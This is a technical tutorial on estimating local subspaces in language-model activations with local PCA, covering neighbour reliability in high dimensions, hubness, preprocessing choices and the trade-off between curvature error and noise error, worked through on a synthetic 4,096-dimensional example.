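# Choosing neighbourhood size and cluster number when estimating local subspaces in high-dimensional activations

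## Local subspaces in activations and the settings that must be chosen

Local subspace estimation methods describe a neural network's internal states by dividing them into small regions and fitting a flat space of few dimensions to each, much as a set of flat street maps can cover a round earth. The underlying technique is principal component analysis (PCA), which comes from statistics. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, apply it to language models. Their results depend on three settings they must choose: how many states make up a neighbourhood, how many regions to use, and how many dimensions each flat space gets.

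### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, each layer holds a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers often record activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. *ICA Lens* (2026), which decomposes activations by another method, uses one million residual-stream activations from each of three models. The number of coordinates in an activation, D, varies by model. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) lists 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each of that model's activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and n activations form a cloud of n points.

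### From single directions to local subspaces

Many tools for reading activations search for global directions. A global direction represents the same concept everywhere in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly it expresses the concept. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few such directions from a large learned dictionary.

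Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, questioned whether single directions are enough. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, and projecting it onto any single direction gives some days from opposite sides nearly the same value. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more elaborate shape when they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace captures 95% of the variance among them.

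Single directions can still reproduce such shapes, but many may be needed. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a lower bound on the number needed when a dictionary may use only one direction at a time. For a feature whose values lie at distance t from the origin and fill part of a plane, the number of directions needed for an error of at most ε grows at least in proportion to t/ε. If the feature fills part of a three-dimensional space, the number grows at least as (t/ε)², so halving the error quadruples the bound. A basis of two or three directions would be enough if the dictionary could use them together. Restricting it to one at a time leads to feature splitting, where one concept is spread over many similar dictionary entries.

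That argument supports using subspaces instead of single directions, but the subspaces could still be global. Huang and Hahn (2025), for instance, in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn one rotation of the whole activation space and cut the rotated axes into blocks, so that every activation is decomposed along the same blocks. Local analysis lets the directions differ between regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from earlier findings that activations cluster by meaning and vary in only a few ways inside a cluster. In Llama-3.1-8B they found one region centred on the token "National", where the main directions separate sports leagues from commissions and historic registers. In another region, which covers film genres, the directions separate fantasy from sitcoms and detective stories.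 There is little reason to expect the first region's directions to mean anything in the second.

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared local subspaces with a single global one. They divided 120,000 activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 256 clusters and kept 16 directions in each. On 30,000 new activations, this local model captured 84.0% of the variance, against 74.5% for a global subspace with 256 directions. Each activation could draw on up to 16 local subspaces at once, so both models used at most 256 directions per activation, but the local model could choose them from a pool of 4,096. The results therefore support local structure but do not show that one 16-dimensional subspace describes an activation well.

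### Naming, steering and locating variables

Researchers use the regions in three main ways, and Shafran and colleagues tried all three. To name a region, researchers read the passages whose activations fit it best and look for a common theme. A region may cover only part of a concept. When Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour.

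Steering means changing what a model writes by changing an activation while the model runs. Shafran and colleagues move an activation x part of the way towards the centre μ of a region, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμ, where α runs from 0 to 1. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, this method's median steering score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers they tested. Prompting the model worked better than either method.

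The third use is locating a variable, which means finding the part of an activation that carries a given piece of information. The test is to alter that part and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. How much local subspaces helped depended on the variable. For facts about places, such as a city's continent, the region centres alone did as well on Gemma-2-2B as centres and local subspaces together, and one global model of the same rank matched the local one. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local subspaces, and the single global model reached only 35%.

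A fitted shape can also suggest more structure than the network represents. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days on the weekday circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day shift the representation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts about as large as those for clock times. They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. A smooth curve through seven centres is partly the analyst's interpolation, as is any flat space drawn through a handful of points.

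### The local PCA algorithm

Local PCA is ordinary PCA on a small part of the data. It has four steps:

1. Select k activations that lie close together, x₁ to xₖ.
2. Compute their mean, m = (1/k) Σ xᵢ, and subtract it from each of them. The mean records where the region lies, and the remainders hold the variation inside it.
3. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/k) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ. It has D rows and D columns, and each entry measures how two coordinates vary together.
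4. Find the eigenvectors of C and keep the R eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They span the estimated local subspace, and R is its rank.

An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, λ equals the variance of the points along v, which is why the largest eigenvalues pick out the directions in which the points spread most. (Many programs divide by k − 1 instead of k. This changes the eigenvalues slightly and leaves the directions alone.)

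The four points (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5) have mean (10, 4). Subtracting the mean leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 9, along (1, 1)/√2, and 1, along (1, −1)/√2. The explained variance of a subspace is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Keeping only the direction (1, 1)/√2 therefore explains 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance.

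A projector is the matrix that moves a point to the nearest point of a subspace. If the columns of V are the R eigenvectors, each of length 1, then the projector is P = VVᵀ. In the example, all four entries of P are ½. A new point (12, 4) differs from the mean by (2, 0), which the projector turns into (1, 1). Adding the mean back gives the reconstruction (11, 5). The reconstruction error, (1, −1), is the part of the difference from the mean that lies outside the subspace.

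Judging an estimate also requires a measure of how far apart two subspaces are, such as principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to the first pair within their own subspaces, and so on for R angles. Two lines have only one principal angle. If the true direction in the example were the horizontal axis, that angle would be 45 degrees. In higher dimensions, the average angle can mislead. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and are perpendicular in the tenth, nine angles are zero and one is 90 degrees, so the average is only 9 degrees.

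Projectors give the same information in one number. The sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two projectors is twice the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. For the two lines at 45 degrees, it is 1. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2018), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, measure the error of local PCA with this distance, though their description omits the factor of two.

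### Neighbourhoods or clusters

The first step, selecting points that lie close together, can be done in two ways. In the neighbourhood method, the analyst picks a centre and takes its k nearest activations, or all activations within a radius r. Repeating this for many centres gives overlapping neighbourhoods, each with its own subspace. The subspace can then turn gradually from one centre to the next, which suits a surface that bends smoothly.

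The clustering form divides the data set into K separate regions and runs PCA once in each. The regions usually come from K-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until little changes. Shafran and colleagues start with K-means, then fit the regions and subspaces together in a mixture of factor analysers. Storing one subspace per cluster takes less space than storing one per activation. With 4,096 coordinates and ten directions per subspace, the directions take about 41 million numbers for a thousand clusters and about 41 billion for a million activations. But clusters have hard borders, so two nearly identical activations on either side of a border get different subspaces.

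### How the settings depend on one another

In the clustering form, the average number of points per region is n/K, so choosing K also sets a typical neighbourhood size. Shafran and colleagues trained on 100 million activations with K at 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The average region therefore had 100,000 activations at K = 1,000 and about 3,100 at K = 32,000.

The neighbourhood size in turn limits the rank. After the mean is subtracted, k points span at most k − 1 directions, so ten points cannot support a rank above nine, and noise makes the estimate unreliable well before that limit. Size also affects how many directions the data seem to need. The character-count curve of Gurnee and colleagues has local dimension d = 1, because a single number fixes the position along it. A short enough piece of the curve is almost straight, so rank 1 describes it well, but the whole curve needs rank 6 to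 capture 95% of the variance. The rank is higher for the whole curve because, as Kaslovsky and Meyer point out, PCA can accommodate a bend only by adding dimensions beyond those of the surface itself.

More regions and more directions per region are therefore partly interchangeable. Shafran and colleagues fixed the rank at 10 and found that the reconstruction error at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.064 to 0.051 and then 0.045 as the number of regions, K, rose. On the smaller data sets for locating variables, they tried between 25 and 250 regions with ranks from 10 to 50 and reported the best combination for each task. Because the error keeps falling as K grows, it gives no obvious place to stop, and neither K nor the rank has a right value independent of the other.

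It makes sense to begin with the distances, because both forms of local PCA assume that nearby activations are alike, and if that assumption fails, no later choice can correct for it. Neighbourhood size comes next, since a neighbourhood that is too large includes curvature and one that is too small gives noisy estimates. The eigenvalues of neighbourhoods of the chosen size then guide the choice of rank. For analysts who want clusters, n/k then gives a first guess at how many to use. The last step is to test whether the subspaces remain stable when the data change slightly, and whether the same procedure reports similar structure in null data, which are artificial data built without that structure. If a test fails, the analyst usually has to go back to the neighbourhood size.

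### A synthetic example

These choices are easier to follow on an artificial data set with a known answer. The one used here has as many coordinates as Llama-3.1-8B's activations and as many points as the samples in *ICA Lens*, but no network produced it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, D | 4,096 |
| Points, n | 1,000,000 |
| Local dimension, d | 10 |
| Radius of the surface | 1 |
| Principal curvatures | 2 in each of the ten directions, all bending into one normal direction |
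| Standard deviation of the noise, per coordinate | 0.02 |

A principal curvature measures how sharply a surface bends along one direction. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define its size as the inverse of the radius of the circle that best fits the bend, so a curvature of 2 corresponds to a circle of radius ½. A normal direction is perpendicular to the surface.

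The construction follows the surface model of Kaslovsky and Meyer. The first ten coordinates, ℓ₁ to ℓ₁₀, are drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1. The eleventh is half the sum of their squares, each multiplied by the curvature in its direction, which here equals ℓ₁² + … + ℓ₁₀². The other 4,085 coordinates are zero, so the points form a ten-dimensional bowl. The construction then adds independent Gaussian noise to all 4,096 coordinates. At the bottom of the bowl, the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface there, is spanned by the first ten axes. Local PCA should recover this subspace, and the principal angles measure its error. Real activations need not lie on a single smooth surface, and their noise need not be equally strong in all directions.

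## Checking whether nearest neighbours can be trusted

Local PCA begins with a list of nearby activations, usually chosen by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences. With thousands of coordinates, two problems are common in these lists. The distances from a point to its neighbours can be so similar that small errors determine which ones rank as nearest. A few points can also appear in the lists of hundreds of others with which they have little in common. An analyst can measure both problems before choosing a neighbourhood size.

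### Distance concentration

Distance concentration is the tendency of all pairwise distances to become nearly equal as the number of coordinates grows. In the simplest case, two points each have D independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference in one coordinate has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over D coordinates, the squared distance has mean 2D and standard deviation √(8D).

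The distance is then about √(2D). A small change in the squared distance changes the distance by about that amount divided by twice the distance, so the standard deviation of the distance is about √(8D) / (2√(2D)) = 1. The mean distance therefore grows with D while the standard deviation stays near 1.

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, no pair was closer than 20 and most were around 25 apart, close to the predicted 24.5. In 3 dimensions, the same formula gives a typical distance of 2.4, so a spread of 1 in the distances is enough to separate near points from far ones.

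Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the result for a wider class of data with independent coordinates. The spread of distances divided by their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, this ratio is about 1.1%. A related measure, relative contrast, is the difference between the farthest and nearest distances from a point, divided by the nearest distance. Among a million such points, the nearest would be at a distance of about 86 and the farthest at about 95, giving a relative contrast of about 0.1.

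Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the variance of the distance, divided by its squared mean, falls to zero as the dimension grows, the nearest and farthest points end up at practically the same distance. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in 2009, so distances concentrate in this way only if that ratio falls to zero.

The converse matters because the coordinates of activations are far from independent. Without noise, every point in the running example would have zeros in 4,085 of its 4,096 coordinates. The distances between points would be the same as in data with only the other eleven coordinates, and adding more zeros would not change them. Distance concentration can therefore be avoided in structured data with a low local dimension. Well-separated clusters also help, because distances between clusters exceed those within them, but the points inside one cluster may still be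 almost equidistant.

Real activations seem to fall somewhere in between. Nielsen and colleagues took the last-layer activations of five language models for 20-word snippets. For the open model Pythia, every distance between snippets from a collection of books was above 15 and only two were below 20, but the distances varied more than in the Gaussian illustration. The gap near zero is, on its own, weak evidence that nearest neighbours are unreliable, because random snippets include few near-duplicates and would leave a gap even if distance tracked meaning perfectly.

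### What noise does to a neighbour list

In the running example, every coordinate has noise with variance 0.02², or 0.0004. The difference between two points therefore has noise with variance 0.0008 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, this adds 4,096 × 0.0008, or about 3.28, to the average squared distance.

A constant addition would leave the ranking alone. What matters is how much the addition varies among the candidates for one point's list. Write e for the noise in that point and f for the noise in a candidate. The noise adds |e|² + |f|² − 2e·f to the squared distance, and |e|² is the same for every candidate. The term |f|² has a standard deviation of about 0.036, and 2e·f one of about 0.051. Together they give √(0.036² + 0.051²), or about 0.063. (The noise also interacts with the true difference between the points, which raises the figure to roughly 0.067.)

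Suppose two candidates lie at true distances of 0.4 and 0.5. Their squared distances are 0.16 and 0.25, which differ by only 0.09. With the average noise added, the candidates appear to lie at about 1.85 and 1.88. Each squared distance also has its own error, and the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of nearly 0.1, so the farther candidate appears closer about one time in six.

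An error one time in six has a large effect because the farther candidates greatly outnumber the nearer ones. About 54 of the million points lie within a true distance of 0.4 from the bottom of the bowl, and about 380 lie within 0.5. If the analyst takes the 54 points with the smallest noisy distances, only about 22 of them are among the true 54. The rest come from farther out, a few of them from about 0.55. The noisy list is still local, since most points on the surface lie much farther away, but it covers a wider region than the true 54 nearest points do.

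### Hubs

The second problem is that some points appear in too many neighbour lists. Let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k over the data set is always k, because each point has exactly k neighbours in its list. A hub is a point whose N_k is far above k. Most of the points that list a hub cannot be in the hub's own list, which has only k places. For example, if k is 10 and a hub appears in 100 lists, at least 90 of those 100 points are missing from its own list.

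Three numbers summarise the problem for a whole data set. The first is the skewness of the counts, the average of ((N_k(x) − k) / s)³, where s is their standard deviation. It is near zero when the counts are symmetric around k and grows when a few are very large. The second is the share of antihubs, the points that appear in no other point's neighbour list. The third compares the counts of the 1% of points with the highest counts to the average count.

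Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer to all the others. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain this in *GICDM* for Gaussian data, where two random points are nearly perpendicular as seen from the centre. By Pythagoras, their squared distance is then close to |x|² + |y|², so a point with a smaller |x|² is nearer to every other point. Deleting the hubs does not help, since the next most central points replace them. When points are spread evenly over a sphere, none is more central than another, and Salvy and colleagues found no hubs in such data even in 32 dimensions. Following earlier work, they attribute hubs to uneven density. A point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in dense regions appear in more neighbour lists.

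The same thing happens in the running example because the term |f|² is part of a candidate's squared distance to every other point. If a candidate's noise is, by chance, two standard deviations smaller than average, all of those squared distances fall by about 0.07, which is most of the difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

Nielsen and colleagues used k = 10 and counted a point as a hub if its N_10 was at least 100. The table gives their results for 50,000 snippets from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The last column gives the hub count after they scaled every activation to length 1.

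| Model | Hubs | Skewness | Largest N_10 | Hubs at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 43.3 | 2,723 | 201 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 12.4 | 887 | 156 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 11.0 | 700 | 180 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 4.1 | 279 | 34 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 3.6 | 220 | 41 |

All five models have activations with a similar number of coordinates, so that number alone cannot explain why they range from 41 hubs to 404. Training also matters, since Pythia's activations had no hubs by this definition and a skewness of 1.5 after 512 training steps.

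Image and audio models have the same problem. Using k = 5, Salvy and colleagues examined 17 combinations of a data set and an embedding, the vector that a trained encoder assigns to an image or recording. If there were no hubs, they would expect the 1% of points that appear most often in neighbour lists to appear slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and fewer than 1% of points to be antihubs. The top 1% actually appeared between 4.4 and 16.6 times as often as average, and 9% to 31% of points were antihubs.

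Some hubs are harmless. A language model predicts the next token by comparing the activation for the current context with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues found very large hubs in this comparison, but these hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often reasonable predictions. On the Pile, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not.

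Nielsen and colleagues got worse results from comparisons that the model does not itself compute. When they compared vocabulary vectors with one another, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces. When they compared contexts with one another, as local PCA does, the hubs appeared in the neighbour lists of snippets on unrelated subjects. The judgement that the subjects were unrelated is based on reading examples. The activations came only from the last layer, so an analyst working elsewhere in a network should measure the neighbour counts again.

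### Coordinates with very large values

Euclidean distance sums squared differences across coordinates, so one coordinate with a wide spread can outweigh thousands of others. If the running example had an extra coordinate with a standard deviation of 2 and no connection to the surface, that coordinate would add 8 to the average squared distance, compared with about 1.7 from the surface and 3.28 from the noise. A point's nearest neighbours would then mostly be points with similar values in that coordinate.

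A large coordinate that hardly varies barely affects Euclidean distance, because it nearly cancels in the subtraction, but it distorts cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations measured from the origin. Suppose two activations share a value of 10 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 2. Their cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96. Without the shared coordinate, it would be 0.

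*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) describes earlier work on "rogue dimensions" in language models, a few coordinates that dominated the cosine but had little influence on the model's decisions. Huang and Hahn measured a related effect in GPT-2, using 32 principal components instead of single coordinates. At layer 6, these 32 directions held about 78% of the variance. Replacing an activation's values in them with values from another sentence reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.22 on its internal scoring scale. Replacing the values in the 192 directions with the least variance reduced it by 1.48. Per direction, the two groups had about the same effect, so a distance based on raw variance gives the 32 directions far more weight than their effect on that task justifies.

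### Preprocessing and its costs

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every activation. It does not change Euclidean distances, but it removes the part of cosine similarity that comes only from a shared non-zero mean. In Lopez Fune's simulations, data with a non-zero mean had a high average cosine at any dimension, and standardising the data brought that average close to zero. The cosines then concentrated around zero with a spread of about 1/√D, where D is the dimension, so centring does not make neighbours easier to tell apart.

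Rescaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This keeps outlier coordinates from dominating the distances, but it also magnifies any coordinate that holds only noise. In the running example, the 4,085 noise coordinates would receive the same weight as the eleven that describe the surface. The random spread within a neighbour list would rise to about 157, far more than the gap of about 2 between the candidates at 0.4 and 0.5. It is safer to rescale only the few coordinates that clearly dominate.

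Running a global PCA first has the opposite effect, because it discards directions with little variance over the whole data set. It works very well in the running example, where ten directions have a variance of about 0.083, the eleventh has 0.020, and the noise has 0.0004 in each direction. If the analyst keeps those eleven directions, the noise adds less than 0.01 to the average squared distance, and the chance of ranking the point at 0.5 as nearer than the one at 0.4 falls from one in six to below 1%.

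Signal and noise rarely separate this cleanly in real activations. A direction that matters in only one region in a thousand contributes little to the global variance, so a global PCA can delete it before the local analysis starts. A global PCA also doesn't necessarily remove hubs. Salvy and colleagues point to earlier findings that hubs depend on the number of directions in which the data really vary, so removing coordinates helps only if it removes information. In the running example, that information is noise, so removing it helps.

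Cosine distance ignores the length of activations, so it ranks neighbours exactly as Euclidean distance does once every activation is scaled to length 1. In the table above, using cosine distance more than halved the number of hubs for Pythia and Llama but made almost no difference for OPT and OLMo. However, length may carry information that cosine distance discards, and the result depends on where the origin lies. In the running example, the bottom of the bowl is at the origin, so activations there are mostly noise and point in random directions. Huang and Hahn tried both distances in their method and found that cosine distance performed similarly or slightly worse.

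Hubness reduction changes the distances directly. One version, local scaling, divides the distance between x and y by √(μ(x)μ(y)), where μ(x) is the average distance from x to its own nearest neighbours. Points in dense places have a small μ, so the division pushes them away from other points. Salvy and colleagues repeated this step until μ was the same for all points. On their image and audio data, the 1% of points that appeared most often in neighbour lists had originally appeared 8.8 times as often as average. One round brought this down to 3.1 and ten rounds to 1.7, with almost no antihubs left. But the procedure compares all pairs, which for a million activations means about 500 billion distances. It also deliberately evens out density, which may be part of what the analyst wants to study.

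Fewer hubs do not guarantee better neighbours. Nielsen and Hansen tested this by classifying newsgroup posts by the labels of their nearest neighbours, using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a trained model assigns to whole texts. Their best method reshaped every coordinate to a normal distribution, scaled each embedding to length 1 and then favoured pairs in which each embedding was close to the other relative to the rest. For four pretrained models, skewness fell from between 6.6 and 11.5 to about 2. The classifier's error rate fell by only two or three percentage points, from around 30%, so most of its mistakes had other causes.

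On two other collections of text, the same models had a skewness of about 2 before correction, and the correction hardly changed the error rate. Across the 540 models that Nielsen and Hansen trained, it helped in every case with a skewness above 3. That is a reasonable threshold for considering a correction, though it comes from text classification and probably won't transfer exactly to other uses. It is also useful to inspect the hubs first, because some of the largest in the newsgroup data were empty posts, which an analyst can delete.

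An option that takes less computation is to keep only mutual neighbours, pairs of points that appear in each other's lists. Pythia's largest hub appeared in 887 lists but could keep at most ten mutual neighbours. Antihubs would keep none, which would leave 9% to 31% of the points in the image and audio data without a neighbourhood. The method therefore works better for choosing reliable centres than for covering a whole data set.

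An analyst can use these adjusted distances only to select the neighbours and then fit the local PCA to the original activations, which keeps the subspace's directions in the network's own coordinates.

### Distances inside subspaces

All the remedies so far produce one distance for the whole activation. Huang and Hahn measure distances separately inside the blocks of rotated axes that they learn. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, uses these distances to choose the rotation:

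1. Rotate a batch of activations and cut the new coordinates into blocks.
2. In each block, find the nearest neighbour of every activation, using only the coordinates in that block.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average of these distances, and repeat.

A network may store several variables in separate subspaces, with each variable taking one value at a time. If so, the activations in a block of dimensions that matches one variable gather along a few lines, and each has a close neighbour. A block that mixes two variables has to hold every combination of their values, so the points are more spread out and their neighbours are farther away. Huang and Hahn set the block sizes by starting with blocks of 32 dimensions and merging two blocks when the values in one give enough information about the values in the other.

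In one GPT-2 block, the neighbours of the token "a" shared the current token. In others, they shared the previous token, the position in the text or the topic. Two activations can therefore be close in one respect and distant in another, which a single distance cannot represent.

Huang and Hahn tested the blocks by replacing one at a time with values from another sentence. If a block matches a variable, changing that variable's value should work mainly through that block. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 when all blocks contribute equally to nearly 1 when one block is responsible. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks based on sparse autoencoders and at most 0.38 for those from ordinary PCA.

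This test is more informative than the neighbour distances, which the method makes short by design. But Huang and Hahn used the same test to choose their settings, and other settings scored as low as 0.52. The blocks are global and perpendicular to one another, and several of the small ones had no clear meaning. The blocks can be used to choose which neighbours to compare, but the local subspaces within each block would still need to be fitted.

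### The neighbour-overlap test

A short experiment can check whether the lists are stable enough to use:

1. Choose about a thousand activations at random and find the k nearest neighbours of each in the full data set.
2. Add independent noise to every activation, with roughly the standard deviation that the analyst suspects is already present.
3. Find the neighbours again, count how many appear in both lists and divide by k.
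4. Average this overlap over the chosen activations, and repeat for several values of k and each preprocessing method under consideration.

Two unrelated lists of k neighbours, drawn from n points, would overlap by k/(n − 1) on average. *Are we describing the same sound?* (Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of overlap, with a random baseline, to compare text embeddings with musicians' groupings of 150 words. With 150 words and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.07. With a million activations and k = 100, it is 0.0001, so even a low overlap can be far above chance.

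Lopez Fune ran a similar test on 500 artificial points, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. This score is stricter, because lists that share half their members get one third instead of one half. The score dropped sharply as the dimension rose from 2 towards 10,000. The data had no low-dimensional structure, so they are close to the worst case for activations.

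Instead of adding noise, the analyst can split the coordinates into two random halves, find the neighbours using each half, and compare the lists. This reveals lists that depend on a few outlier coordinates, but it can also flag reliable lists. In the running example, the split would divide the eleven informative coordinates between the halves, so the lists would differ even without noise. Randomly rotating the data first avoids this by spreading the information over all coordinates, but it also spreads out the outlier coordinates, so the check can no longer reveal lists that depend on them.

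Local PCA needs points that represent the region, which need not be the exact nearest neighbours, so the overlap has no natural pass mark. In the running example, the noisy list of 54 shares only about 40% of its members with the true one, yet nearly all of its points lie within 0.55 of the centre. Swapping one nearby point for another does little harm, but replacements do more harm when they are hubs from unrelated regions or lie so far out that the surface has begun to bend. An analyst who finds a low overlap should therefore check which points entered the list and compare their distances after a global PCA has removed some of the noise.

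## How neighbourhood size trades curvature error against noise

Even with a reliable neighbour list, the number of points to use still has to be chosen. Using too many causes curvature error, and too few causes noise error. Kaslovsky and Meyer worked out how both errors depend on the neighbourhood's radius, mainly for neighbourhoods with more points than coordinates. Neighbourhoods of activations often have fewer points than coordinates, in which case a model from random matrix theory gives better estimates.

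### How the number of points depends on radius and dimension

The volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If n points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, a smaller ball of radius r inside it holds about k = n × r^d of them. In the running example, n is a million and d is 10, so a neighbourhood centred on the bottom of the bowl holds about 105 points at a radius of 0.4, 977 at 0.5 and 6,047 at 0.6.

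These radii are measured along the tangent space, so they use only the first ten coordinates. The earlier counts of 54 points within 0.4 and 380 within 0.5 used distances that also included the eleventh coordinate, the height of the bowl. A point with r = 0.4 has height 0.16 and lies 0.43 from the bottom. Both distances rank the points in the same order because the bowl bends equally in every direction. Kaslovsky and Meyer found that the two orders differ on a surface that bends more in some directions than in others.

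When the local dimension d is 10, doubling k increases the radius by only 7%, since 2^(1/10) is about 1.07, whereas on a curve (d = 1) it doubles the radius. When d is high, an analyst can therefore vary k widely without changing the curvature error much, but a slightly smaller radius can leave a neighbourhood almost empty.

Noise makes the radius hard to observe. The squared distance from a noise-free centre to a noisy point is about r² plus the squared height plus σ²D, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. In the running example σ²D is 1.64, so radii of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 appear as 1.35, 1.40 and 1.46. Increasing the true radius from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore raises the observed radius by only 8%, but multiplies the number of points in the neighbourhood by 58.

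In real data, the centre point is also noisy, which shifts the whole neighbourhood. Kaslovsky and Meyer estimate a cleaner centre by computing the mean of the points within many different radii and extrapolating to a radius of zero. They tested this on 50,000 points from a three-dimensional bowl in 20 dimensions, starting from centres displaced by roughly 0.1 in each normal coordinate. The largest remaining error in any coordinate averaged 0.016.

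### Separating the flat part, the curved part and the noise

Kaslovsky and Meyer write each point as a sum of three vectors, ℓ + c + e. The vector ℓ is the point's position in the tangent space, c is its height above that space, and e is noise. In the running example, ℓ occupies the first ten coordinates, c the eleventh and e all 4,096. PCA on ℓ alone would recover the tangent space exactly. The analyst has only the sum, so the error in the estimate depends on how far c and e turn the leading eigenvectors away from the tangent space.

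When points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius r evenly, the fraction within distance t of the centre is (t/r)^d. Averaging t² gives a mean squared distance of r² × d/(d + 2). The d directions contribute equally to this, so each tangent direction has variance r²/(d + 2).

The height of the surface is proportional to the square of the distance from the centre, so the variance of the height within a neighbourhood of radius r is proportional to r⁴. For a bowl with one normal direction and the same curvature κ in all d tangent directions, the variance is κ²dr⁴ / ((d + 2)²(d + 4)). With κ = 2 and d = 10, this is about 0.0198 × r⁴. The noise has the same variance, σ², in every direction and at every radius.

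| Radius r | Points k | Variance in each tangent direction | Variance from curvature | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 105 | 0.0133 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 977 | 0.0208 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 6,047 | 0.0300 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0833 | 0.0198 | 0.0004 |

Doubling the radius multiplies the tangent variance by 4 and the curvature variance by 16, and several procedures for choosing the neighbourhood size use this difference. In the running example, the two variances would become equal at a radius of about 2.05, well beyond the edge of the surface. The variances in the table assume an unlimited sample, and PCA eigenvalues can be quite different when there are fewer points than coordinates.

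### A bound on the subspace error

The error here is the square root of the projector distance introduced earlier. It can be at most √(2d), or 4.47 for d = 10. Leaving out constants that depend on the required probability, the bound of Kaslovsky and Meyer is

error ≤ (2√2 / √k) × leakage / gap

where

leakage = A r³ + σ√(d(D − d)) × [σ + r/√(d + 2) + √B r² / ((d + 2)√(2(d + 4)))]

gap = r²/(d + 2) − B r⁴ / (2(d + 2)²(d + 4)) − σ²(√d + √(D − d))

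A and B summarise the curvature. A is the square root of the sum of all squared principal curvatures. B reduces to 2dmκ² when m normal directions all have curvature κ. In the running example, A is √40, or about 6.3, and B is 80.

The leakage measures how strongly curvature and noise pull the estimated directions out of the tangent space. Its first term, A r³, covers chance correlations between a point's position and its height. The terms in square brackets cover correlations between the noise inside the tangent space and the noise outside it, between position and noise, and between height and noise. The quantities in each pair are uncorrelated under the model, so the chance correlations shrink as points are added, which is why the formula divides by √k.

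The gap is the tangent variance minus allowances for curvature and noise. In a very small neighbourhood, the noise allowance exceeds the tangent variance, so the gap is negative and the bound gives no information. As r grows, the gap becomes positive and k rises, so the bound falls. If r keeps growing, the r⁴ term eventually brings the gap back to zero.

For some surfaces the gap is never positive. It is a quadratic expression in r², and it is positive for some radius only if

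Bσ² < (d + 4) / (2(√d + √(D − d)))

Kaslovsky and Meyer call this condition a geometric uncertainty principle, because curvature and noise can't both be large if it holds. In the running example, the left side is 0.032 and the right side is 0.104, so the noise could rise from 0.02 to about 0.036 per coordinate before the condition failed.

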